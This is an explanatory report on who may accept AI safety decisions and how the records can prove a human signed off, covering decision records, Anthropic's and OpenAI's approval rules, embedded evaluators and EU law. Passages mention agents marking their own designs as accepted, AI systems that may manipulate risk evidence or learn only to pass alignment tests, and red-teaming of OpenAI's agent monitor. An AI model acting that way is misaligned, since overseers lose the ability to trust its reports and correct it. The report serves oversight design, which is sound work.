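# Human sign-off on AI safety decisions: who may mark a design as accepted, and how the record can prove it

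## What does it mean to mark a safety design as accepted?

Organisations that build advanced AI systems make many safety decisions, such as how strict a misuse filter should be or whether a new model has become capable enough to need stronger protection. They write each one down in a decision record, a short document that states the decision, the reasons for it, the alternatives and its current status. The status is usually a single word, such as "proposed" while people are still discussing the design. Accepting a decision means giving its record the status that makes it binding. When a person with the authority to accept a decision accepts one that someone or something else proposed, this is called ratification.

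When people did all of this work, it seldom mattered who typed the word "accepted". Now agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as file editors) draft many of the designs and reviews, and can often edit the status field too. Someone who finds "accepted" in a register therefore has reason to ask whether a person accepted the design.

### Decision records and their statuses

The form comes from software engineering. Michael Nygard proposed it in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), on the website of the software company Cognitect. Nygard argued that a new developer who doesn't know the reasons for a puzzling old choice can only accept it blindly or change it blindly, and that either can damage the project. He proposed writing a numbered text file of one or two pages for each important decision and storing it beside the code. Each file has five parts: a title, the context,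 the decision, its status, and the consequences, including the unwelcome ones. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Nygard with the term but not with the older idea of a decision log, and recommends short decision records outside software architecture too.

Nygard used four statuses: proposed, accepted, deprecated and superseded. clan.lol's *Decision record template by Michael Nygard* adds "rejected", and the CleverAgents software project adds a "draft" stage before "proposed". CleverAgents' *Architecture Decision Records* is unusually exact about what may change at each stage, and the table below follows its rules.

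| Status | Meaning | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author is still writing, and questions may be open | Everything except the record's number |
| Proposed | The text is complete and reviewers are weighing it | Votes, the status history and minor points of wording |
| Accepted | The decision binds the project | Links to related records |
| Rejected | Reviewers turned the proposal down, and the reasons stay on file | Nothing |
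| Superseded | A newer decision has replaced an accepted one | The link to the replacement and the status history |

A proposed record must end as accepted or rejected and cannot go back to draft. Once accepted, it is frozen, and a team that changes its mind writes a new record to supersede it. If an author could keep editing after acceptance, the word "accepted" would end up attached to a text that nobody had approved.

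Teams do not agree on what "accepted" means, however. For Nygard, a decision is accepted once the project's stakeholders agree with it. CleverAgents requires a review and a vote. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the register of a toolkit for governing AI agents, defines "accepted" as "implemented". But implementation does not show agreement, because code can run for months without anyone having agreed to it.

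The classic format also has no place for the name of the person who accepted the decision. The UK Ministry of Justice's *ADR-000 Record Architecture Decisions* follows Nygard closely, and its status section contains only a tick and the word "Accepted", without a name or date. The page's listed owner appears to be a team's alerts channel. This is harmless for a decision about how to file documents, but it would be a poor way to record that a safeguard against biological weapons is good enough.

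### What AI developers accept

The most familiar kind of safety decision is accepting a safeguard design, which means treating it as adequate. The safeguard might be a classifier, a program that screens requests to a model and blocks requests for dangerous help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes close to a published record of such a decision. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The entry keeps the goal's original wording and target date under a status line that reads "Completed October 6, 2026". This is more than many registers offer, but the status line does not name anyone, and the goal called for Anthropic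 to judge its own success, using a report that compared its findings with those of the bounty hunters.

A second kind of decision is a finding on whether a model or company has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for further precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for developing more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

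In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). On 2 November, the company wrote in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the definition, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Three days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as roughly double the earlier rate of progress, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already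 passed the threshold.

The range of 1.3 to 3 falls on both sides of the threshold of 2, so measurement alone does not settle which status the finding gets. Somebody has to decide, and it matters who makes that decision.

The third kind is acceptance of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. This kind depends most heavily on a person who will be accountable for it, because tests can measure how many harmful requests a filter misses but not how many misses are tolerable.

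Companies do not make their internal registers of these decisions public, and little research studies safety decision records directly. Even METR, which had deep access, reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of what researchers know about approvals comes from software change control, especially from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository that others can review before anyone merges them. The comparison works well for permissions and logs, since teams commonly keep decision records in the same repositories as their code. It is weaker for the quality of decisions, because faulty code often fails a test eventually, while a bad judgment about tolerable risk may have no visible effect until someone gets hurt.

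### One record, from draft to accepted

Suppose a company's register contains record SD-014, on the setting of a misuse filter. The filter scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely the user is to want help with a biological weapon, and blocks any request that scores above a cut-off. At the current cut-off of 0.60, it blocks 97 of 100 harmful test requests, but also 4 in every 1,000 harmless ones, many of them from biology students.

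An agent drafts SD-014, which would raise the cut-off to 0.70. In the agent's tests, the filter at that cut-off stops 94 of the 100 harmful requests and turns away only 1 harmless request in 1,000. The agent can rewrite any part of the record while it is a draft, and adds 0.65 and 0.75 as alternative cut-offs. When the text is complete, the agent moves the record to "proposed", which freezes the wording. A second agent reruns the tests, gets the same numbers, and comments that all the harmful test requests were in English.

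The company has given its head of safeguards authority over filter settings. She reads the record and the comment, and decides that fewer wrongful refusals justify missing three more harmful requests in every hundred, because a separate system checks conversations afterwards. She thereby also accepts the residual risk of a filter that still lets through six in every hundred harmful test requests. A script then updates the status field, and a new line appears in the log: "SD-014, accepted, 12 March, safeguards-team".

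That line in the log is the result of four acts. The drafting agent *prepared* the decision by choosing the options and the tests. The second agent *reviewed* it by checking the work and reporting what it found. The head of safeguards *decided*, and the script *recorded* her decision. Only her decision gives the record its authority. Drafting produces a text, reviewing produces comments and recording produces a log entry, but a decision happens in someone's head and leaves no evidence unless someone creates it. If the drafting agent had changed the status itself on the evening it finished writing, the line in the log could have been identical.

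Organisations that handle money met this problem long ago. Their answer was separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a change may not be the one who approves it. The clerk who writes up a payment does not also sign the cheque, so a mistake or a fraud has to get past two people. What the rule forbids is self-acceptance, the acceptance of a decision by the person, agent or organisation that proposed it. (A stricter rule would reserve acceptance for people, whoever did the drafting.)

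Self-acceptance is easy to find in ordinary software work. In the sample record in the CleverAgents instructions, one person drafted, proposed and accepted a decision on a single day in February 2026, casting the only vote. The decision concerns how much software agents may do without human approval. This broke no rules, because the project requires a vote but not a voter other than the author, and a small project may have no one else to ask. The record at least includes names and dates, so any reader can see how the decision was accepted, which the Ministry of Justice's bare "Accepted" does not show.

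### Agents in every role

Separation of duties assumes that the preparer and the approver are two parties who can disagree. Until recently, people could assume that both were human. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, January 2026) reported that senior engineers at both companies had stopped writing code themselves. Across Anthropic, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (WinBuzzer, 2026), and over 90% of code contributions in September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026).

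The volume of code may matter more than the share. From July to September, each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code on an average day as in 2024. According to the company's prospectus, as quoted by Montoro, engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. But an engineer who meant to read all of that code would have about 45 times as much to read in the same working day. Anthropic lists code review, automated evaluations and safety audits among the tasks Claude already takes part in.

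Research is moving the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the main results: in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90%, with about 30,000 agents working on the main internal platform at any one time. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work. "Leading" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In February Claude led under 1% of the work.

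Anthropic's method for arriving at the 26% is a small example of the problem. The sample of about 15,000 tasks came from staff records, Claude investigated how much AI did in each kind of task, and a separate Claude rater assigned the grades. Human review is also scarce in the company's monitoring of agents. IT之家 reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of them go to a person.

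None of this shows that an agent has accepted a safety decision. In June, by WinBuzzer's account, Anthropic's engineers still chose the work, reviewed the changes and decided what to merge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). SD-014 is hard to classify this way. "Reduce wrongful refusals" sounds like a plan and "set the cut-off to 0.70" like a detail of execution, but the cut-off determines how many dangerous requests get through. The agents that draft such a record, review it and edit its status may also all be copies of one model, with the same blind spots. Anthropic wrote in its November filing that it was considering a change to its scaling policy to keep humans in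 charge of developing its frontier models, as Europa Press reported.

### Authority, identity and judgment

People who read "accepted" beside SD-014 will probably assume that the right person accepted it and knew what she was doing. Any of the three parts of that assumption can be false while the others are true.

*Authority* is the right to make the decision binding on others, and it comes from the organisation's rules. Software permissions don't reliably show who has it. An agent with write access to the register can mark SD-014 as accepted even if the rules don't give it the authority to do so.

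*Identity* is the account or key under which a system records an action. The log entry for SD-014 records the identity as "safeguards-team", which could mean any member of the team or an agent that holds the team's key. A personal account would narrow the possibilities but wouldn't prove that its owner acted, because people let agents work under their own accounts.

*Judgment* is harder to prove. The head of safeguards might have the authority, use her own account, and approve the change without opening the record. She would then be accepting the decision blindly when it is first made, which Nygard hoped to spare even later developers. A written delegation can prove her authority, and a well-guarded credential can be strong evidence of her identity. The evidence of her judgment can only be indirect, such as a question she asked about the English-only tests, a condition she attached, or an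 earlier proposal she turned down.

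## Who may accept a safety decision at the leading AI companies, and who checks them?

The head of safeguards could accept SD-014, the record that loosened a misuse filter, because her company had given her authority over filter settings. More senior people make larger decisions, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on who they are. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer accept the company's risk assessment together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the decision. Each company's board has some power to stop or undo an acceptance. Outside reviewers have seen a great deal of internal evidence and have publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, but no published rule gives any of them the power to stop a decision.

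### Two approvers at Anthropic

Anthropic's main safety record is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report sets out how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, how well its safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the procedure for accepting a report. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026).

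Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks outsiders it trusts for comments too. The report and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether to ratify the assessment as adequate, and they decide on any plans to develop or release models that rest on it.

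The officers then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The Trust's members have no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. They are the most independent people in the process, but they usually learn of an acceptance after it has happened.

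The one exception is when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. In such an analysis, a company might argue that its new model adds little danger because a would-be poisoner could already get some help from any leading competitor's model. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because every company in a race can make this argument about the others at the same time.

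But the policy doesn't assign anyone to decide whether the argument played "a major role". It does make the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting the policy. So the officer, who is one of the two people who could otherwise accept the report without the Board, probably also decides whether they need the Board.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, and the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic considers whether the internal deployments that no earlier report covered still seem reasonable.

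At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report, so they can see what the two officers accepted. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a member of the Board. About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover whether the decisions were good.

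AI also takes part in the process, though acceptance stays with the two officers. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so a member of the model family under assessment has commented on the assessment. In its policy's recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic writes that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It says developers should then seriously consider that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence.

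### One approver at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent rulebook is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Under version 2, staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, who judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. In biology, for instance, a model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model that has crossed the threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those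 safeguards work, and the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest others.

OpenAI's framework reserves all final decisions, including "accepting any residual risks", for "OpenAI Leadership" rather than the Safety Advisory Group. It defines OpenAI Leadership as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. The framework is unusually plain in assigning the acceptance of residual risk to a specific office. Many registers leave that acceptance implicit in some other decision, as SD-014 did.

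However, the framework doesn't require the CEO's delegate to be senior or to have had no part in building the model. If the CEO delegated a release decision to the executive in charge of that release, that executive could both push for the release and accept its residual risk without violating the framework.

The group's position is also weaker than its expertise might suggest. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint members. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The Board oversees Leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The Board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but this only helps if directors learn of the problem before the harm is done.

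If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it admits the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's rule doesn't require an additional approver, whereas Anthropic's rule on marginal risk does.

For models with High capability, the framework calls for separation of duties in access to systems and data, and for more than one person to approve a change to critical infrastructure. But it allows one person to accept the residual risk of the model that runs on that infrastructure.

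| | Anthropic (policy 3.4) | OpenAI (framework 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff prepare two reports and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Who accepts | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a person the CEO designates |
| Who can veto or reverse | The Board and the Trust can each withhold approval, but only where marginal risk plays a major role | The Board can reverse a decision |
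| Who appoints the reviewers | Anthropic picks external reviewers, consulting the Board and with the Trust's approval | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which may seek outside opinions |
| What the company records | The report, internal comments and the officers' decision | The reports to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning |
| What it publishes | A redacted report that discloses each redaction | Test results and reasons for release, plus safeguards for models above the High threshold, with redactions or summaries where necessary |

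Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires the company to publish a named, dated approval. An outsider can still work out who the approvers are at Anthropic, because its policy specifies the two offices, but not at OpenAI, where the approver could be any delegate. Approvers at Google DeepMind are even harder to identify, because the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigns the decision to an internal governance body rather than a named officer. Before a model's general release, that body judges whether the model's safety case (the structured argument that its risks are acceptable) is adequate.

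### Decisions too small for the published rules

SD-014 would probably not reach any of these people. Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep its safeguards in line with its last Risk Report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later edition. The company should also try hard to ensure lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. A team could therefore raise a filter's cut-off without the CEO's approval, and readers of the Risk Report would find out months later, if someone considered the change noteworthy.

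At OpenAI, a change goes to the Safety Advisory Group if it is significant enough that the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. The group decides unclear cases, but someone at a lower level first has to notice that a case is unclear and raise it with the group.

This still allows small changes to add up to a large one. SD-014 cut the share of harmful test requests that the filter blocks from 97% to 94%. Three more changes of the same size would bring it down to 85%. Each might look too minor to report, and four different people might accept the four changes, none of them with authority to accept a filter that misses 15% of harmful requests. A fixed minimum would prevent this. The CEO could, for example, accept a filter that blocks at least 92%, and any decision that would take it below that level would have to go back to the CEO.

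### Does a company that approves its own case engage in self-acceptance?

By the plain meaning of the term, yes. Anthropic's officers accept a report that Anthropic's experts wrote.

Having different people prepare and approve a decision can provide separation of duties, even within one firm. A manager can approve a clerk's payment without an outsider's signature because the manager normally gains nothing from a false payment and has good reason to catch one. But a CEO who accepts a risk assessment may gain a great deal from the release that follows. The experts who wrote the assessment work for that CEO, and OpenAI's advisers also owe their seats to the leadership they advise. These experts and advisers may well be candid, but a reader who sees only "accepted" can't tell whether they were.

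The problem is worse because these decisions now depend more on judgment. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Under the current policy, the officers weigh an argument about risks and benefits. Measuring capability has also become less clear-cut. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", according to its policy history (Anthropic 2026). A second opinion is more useful than usual when the person making a subjective assessment has a stake in the answer.

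Self-assessment can still be useful. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published several lapses of its own. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. An outsider would have had trouble finding either problem. But Anthropic also judged the seriousness of the lapses itself, concluding that all of them posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. Someone without a stake in the matter should have checked that conclusion.

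The Trust comes closest to filling that role from within. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. If the Trust used these powers regularly, it could make accepting a weak report embarrassing, but it could refuse one only in a marginal-risk case.

### What outside reviewers can and cannot block

Unless the Trust requests a review, Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only when two conditions hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Second, the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets the second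 condition.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests) saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about the company and the second is about a model. But the trigger for external review that doesn't depend on the Trust is a highly capable model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore have crossed its own threshold without owing anyone an external review, unless the Trust asked for one.

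In practice, Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires. The evaluator METR lists five reviews of the company's risk and sabotage reports between October 2025 and November 2026, two of which disagreed with the company on something important. The February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) wrote in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

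The other disagreement concerned the August report, in which Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic announced its new finding. Anthropic gave its own reasons for the change, and the timing alone doesn't show that the review caused it.

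A review that arrives in November cannot have informed an acceptance in August, and the procedure causes part of this delay. The officers accept a report before they send it to the Board and the Trust. Within a week of sending it, Anthropic shares the report with external reviewers and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the external review completed before the Board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this. That would help most in marginal-risk cases, when those two bodies have a vote. In every other case, it would help only if the officers also waited for the review before accepting the report.

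Reviewers also can't always show their evidence. For its November reports on research automation, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason and arguably a safety reason too. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who doubt METR's interpretation can't examine that evidence themselves.

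Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence on how fast a company's research is moving is worth more to its competitors than evidence on misaligned agents.

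#### Evaluators inside the building

On 15 October Anthropic began giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with much the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require redactions of sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

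OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. METR had already reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

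Unlike a reviewer who receives a finished report, embedded assessors could catch a weakness before anyone accepts the design. But they have no vote. If the six METR staff concluded that a safeguard was inadequate, Anthropic's two officers could still accept it. METR could then publish its disagreement, subject to redactions.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work full-time inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those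 employees.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary, and it committed to embedded evaluators unilaterally, so it could presumably remove them unilaterally too. The essay's point about staffing appeared a month before the six evaluators moved in, but six is still a small number for a company that runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform.

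The charge that reviewers are too close to the company is harder to settle. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and anyone who is related to, in a relationship with, or living with an employee. The same rule applies to everyone above the reviewer in their own organisation's chain of command. The policy doesn't cover friendships or a shared office, though an accountant might well have to step aside over such ties. However, METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's reasoning fell short or that its finding was doubtful, which one wouldn't expect from a reviewer under the company's influence.

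Cotra (2026), who works at METR but speaks only for herself, raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that people talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If she is right, an outside reviewer's signature would add a second judgment to the company's own, but neither would be a measurement. Redaction is therefore a bigger problem than in accounting, because other researchers need to see the evidence before they can develop standards for weighing it.

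### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even with broad formal access, assessors depend on employees to point out what matters. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear how freely employees can do that.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged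 open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell the evaluator something that company policy forbids. The uncertainty is a problem for anyone who relies on outside assessment. Employees who can't tell which conversations with an assessor might get them fired will probably leave things out, and the assessor won't know what is missing.

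Any OpenAI employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation. These rules cover reports of misconduct, but an assessor may also need ordinary information, such as an engineer's remark over lunch that a test set contains only English prompts. Before the work starts, the company and the embedded assessors could agree on a written list of what staff may discuss with the assessors. The list would protect such conversations better than a whistleblowing policy can, and it would make real leaks easier to identify.

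### Why the companies keep the final decision

The companies do have a case for accepting their own safety decisions, partly because they have more information than outside reviewers. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything that bears on a decision, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its staff can see all of this. It hopes that embedded evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as it does, which implies that they don't yet.

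Speed matters as well. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for a risk that develops suddenly, and its rule against filibustering stops a committee from holding up an urgent decision. The need for speed is a good argument when the decision is to shut something down, but a much weaker one when the decision is to release a model, since a release can usually wait a week. A company could let any one authorised person tighten a safeguard immediately and still require a second, independent approval to loosen one.

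There is also no obvious outside body to hand the decision to. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them. That gap and Cotra's doubts about the science are reasons not to give an evaluator a simple power to pass or fail a model today, but they don't show that a chief executive is any better placed to decide. If nobody can reliably measure the risk, the CEO can't either, and the CEO also has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

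Anthropic's main argument is about competition. It reasons in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A reviewer who looks at a single model can't easily weigh that. But a company could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any release, which is presumably why Anthropic wants the Board and the Trust to approve when the risks from other companies' models play a major role in the case.

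Anthropic's policy states that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), later proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic also set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support such evaluators and their independence. It objects to being the only company that gives an outside reviewer a veto, because its competitors could ignore the reviewer's verdict and carry on.

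## What do laws and older safety standards require of a sign-off?

Under their own policies, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to publish who approved a safety decision and when. AI law doesn't require this either. It obliges developers to assess risks, keep records and put people in charge, but it mostly leaves each company to choose who accepts a decision. Older rules for medicines, cars and business software are more exact about what a signature has to show or how independent a reviewer has to be, but they date from a time when people could assume that anyone using a person's account was human.

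### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and come under Annex I.

A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot new risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The people in charge of the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, according to the Commission's *Article 14* page. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

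The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it, and the logs must identify them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the evidence that SD-014 lacked, because it ties named humans to a particular result. But the two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so much of their use could be exempt.

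None of these duties applies yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties would have begun. According to its preamble, late technical standards and other delays made compliance harder than expected.

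The Act does require a signature elsewhere. For each high-risk system, the provider (usually a company) must draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and keep it for 10 years, according to the European Commission's *Article 47* page. The declaration must include the date, the signer's name and function, and on whose behalf that person signed, according to the list reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's text of Annex IV also requires the technical file to contain test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". July's amendment postponed other sections of the chapter but not the one on the declaration. However, the requirements that the declaration covers don't apply until 2027 or 2028.

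The declaration is a sign-off by a named person, but the Act doesn't specify who in the company must sign it, or require that the signer be someone other than the person who prepared the file. A compliance officer who had no say in the design could sign every declaration.

These requirements almost certainly would not apply to SD-014, because a misuse filter on a general chatbot is not on the high-risk list. The logging and oversight duties also mainly concern a system in operation, so a company could log every request the filter blocked without keeping any evidence of who chose the cut-off. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 requires systems to be able to keep logs but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email".

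### Who answers for risk under the EU Code and California's SB 53

Models like Claude and GPT come under a different part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they meet the Act's safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

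The Code requires a developer to define in advance what would make each large-scale risk acceptable, using measurable tiers of capability for the main risks. The developer must then apply these criteria with a safety margin, for example to allow for tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that people get around. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

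The Code also divides responsibility into four parts:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body *oversees* how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or product development *own* the risk, which means they manage it.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, *supports and monitors* that work and must not also run research or product development.
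- An audit function *assures* the board that the arrangements are adequate.

A company that adopts this arrangement, with some allowance for smaller firms, is presumed to have met the Code's rule on responsibilities. The third role separates duties well, but the Code doesn't specify which of these people decides that a risk is acceptable. A head of product could both own a model's risk and accept it, while the chief risk officer observed but had no vote.

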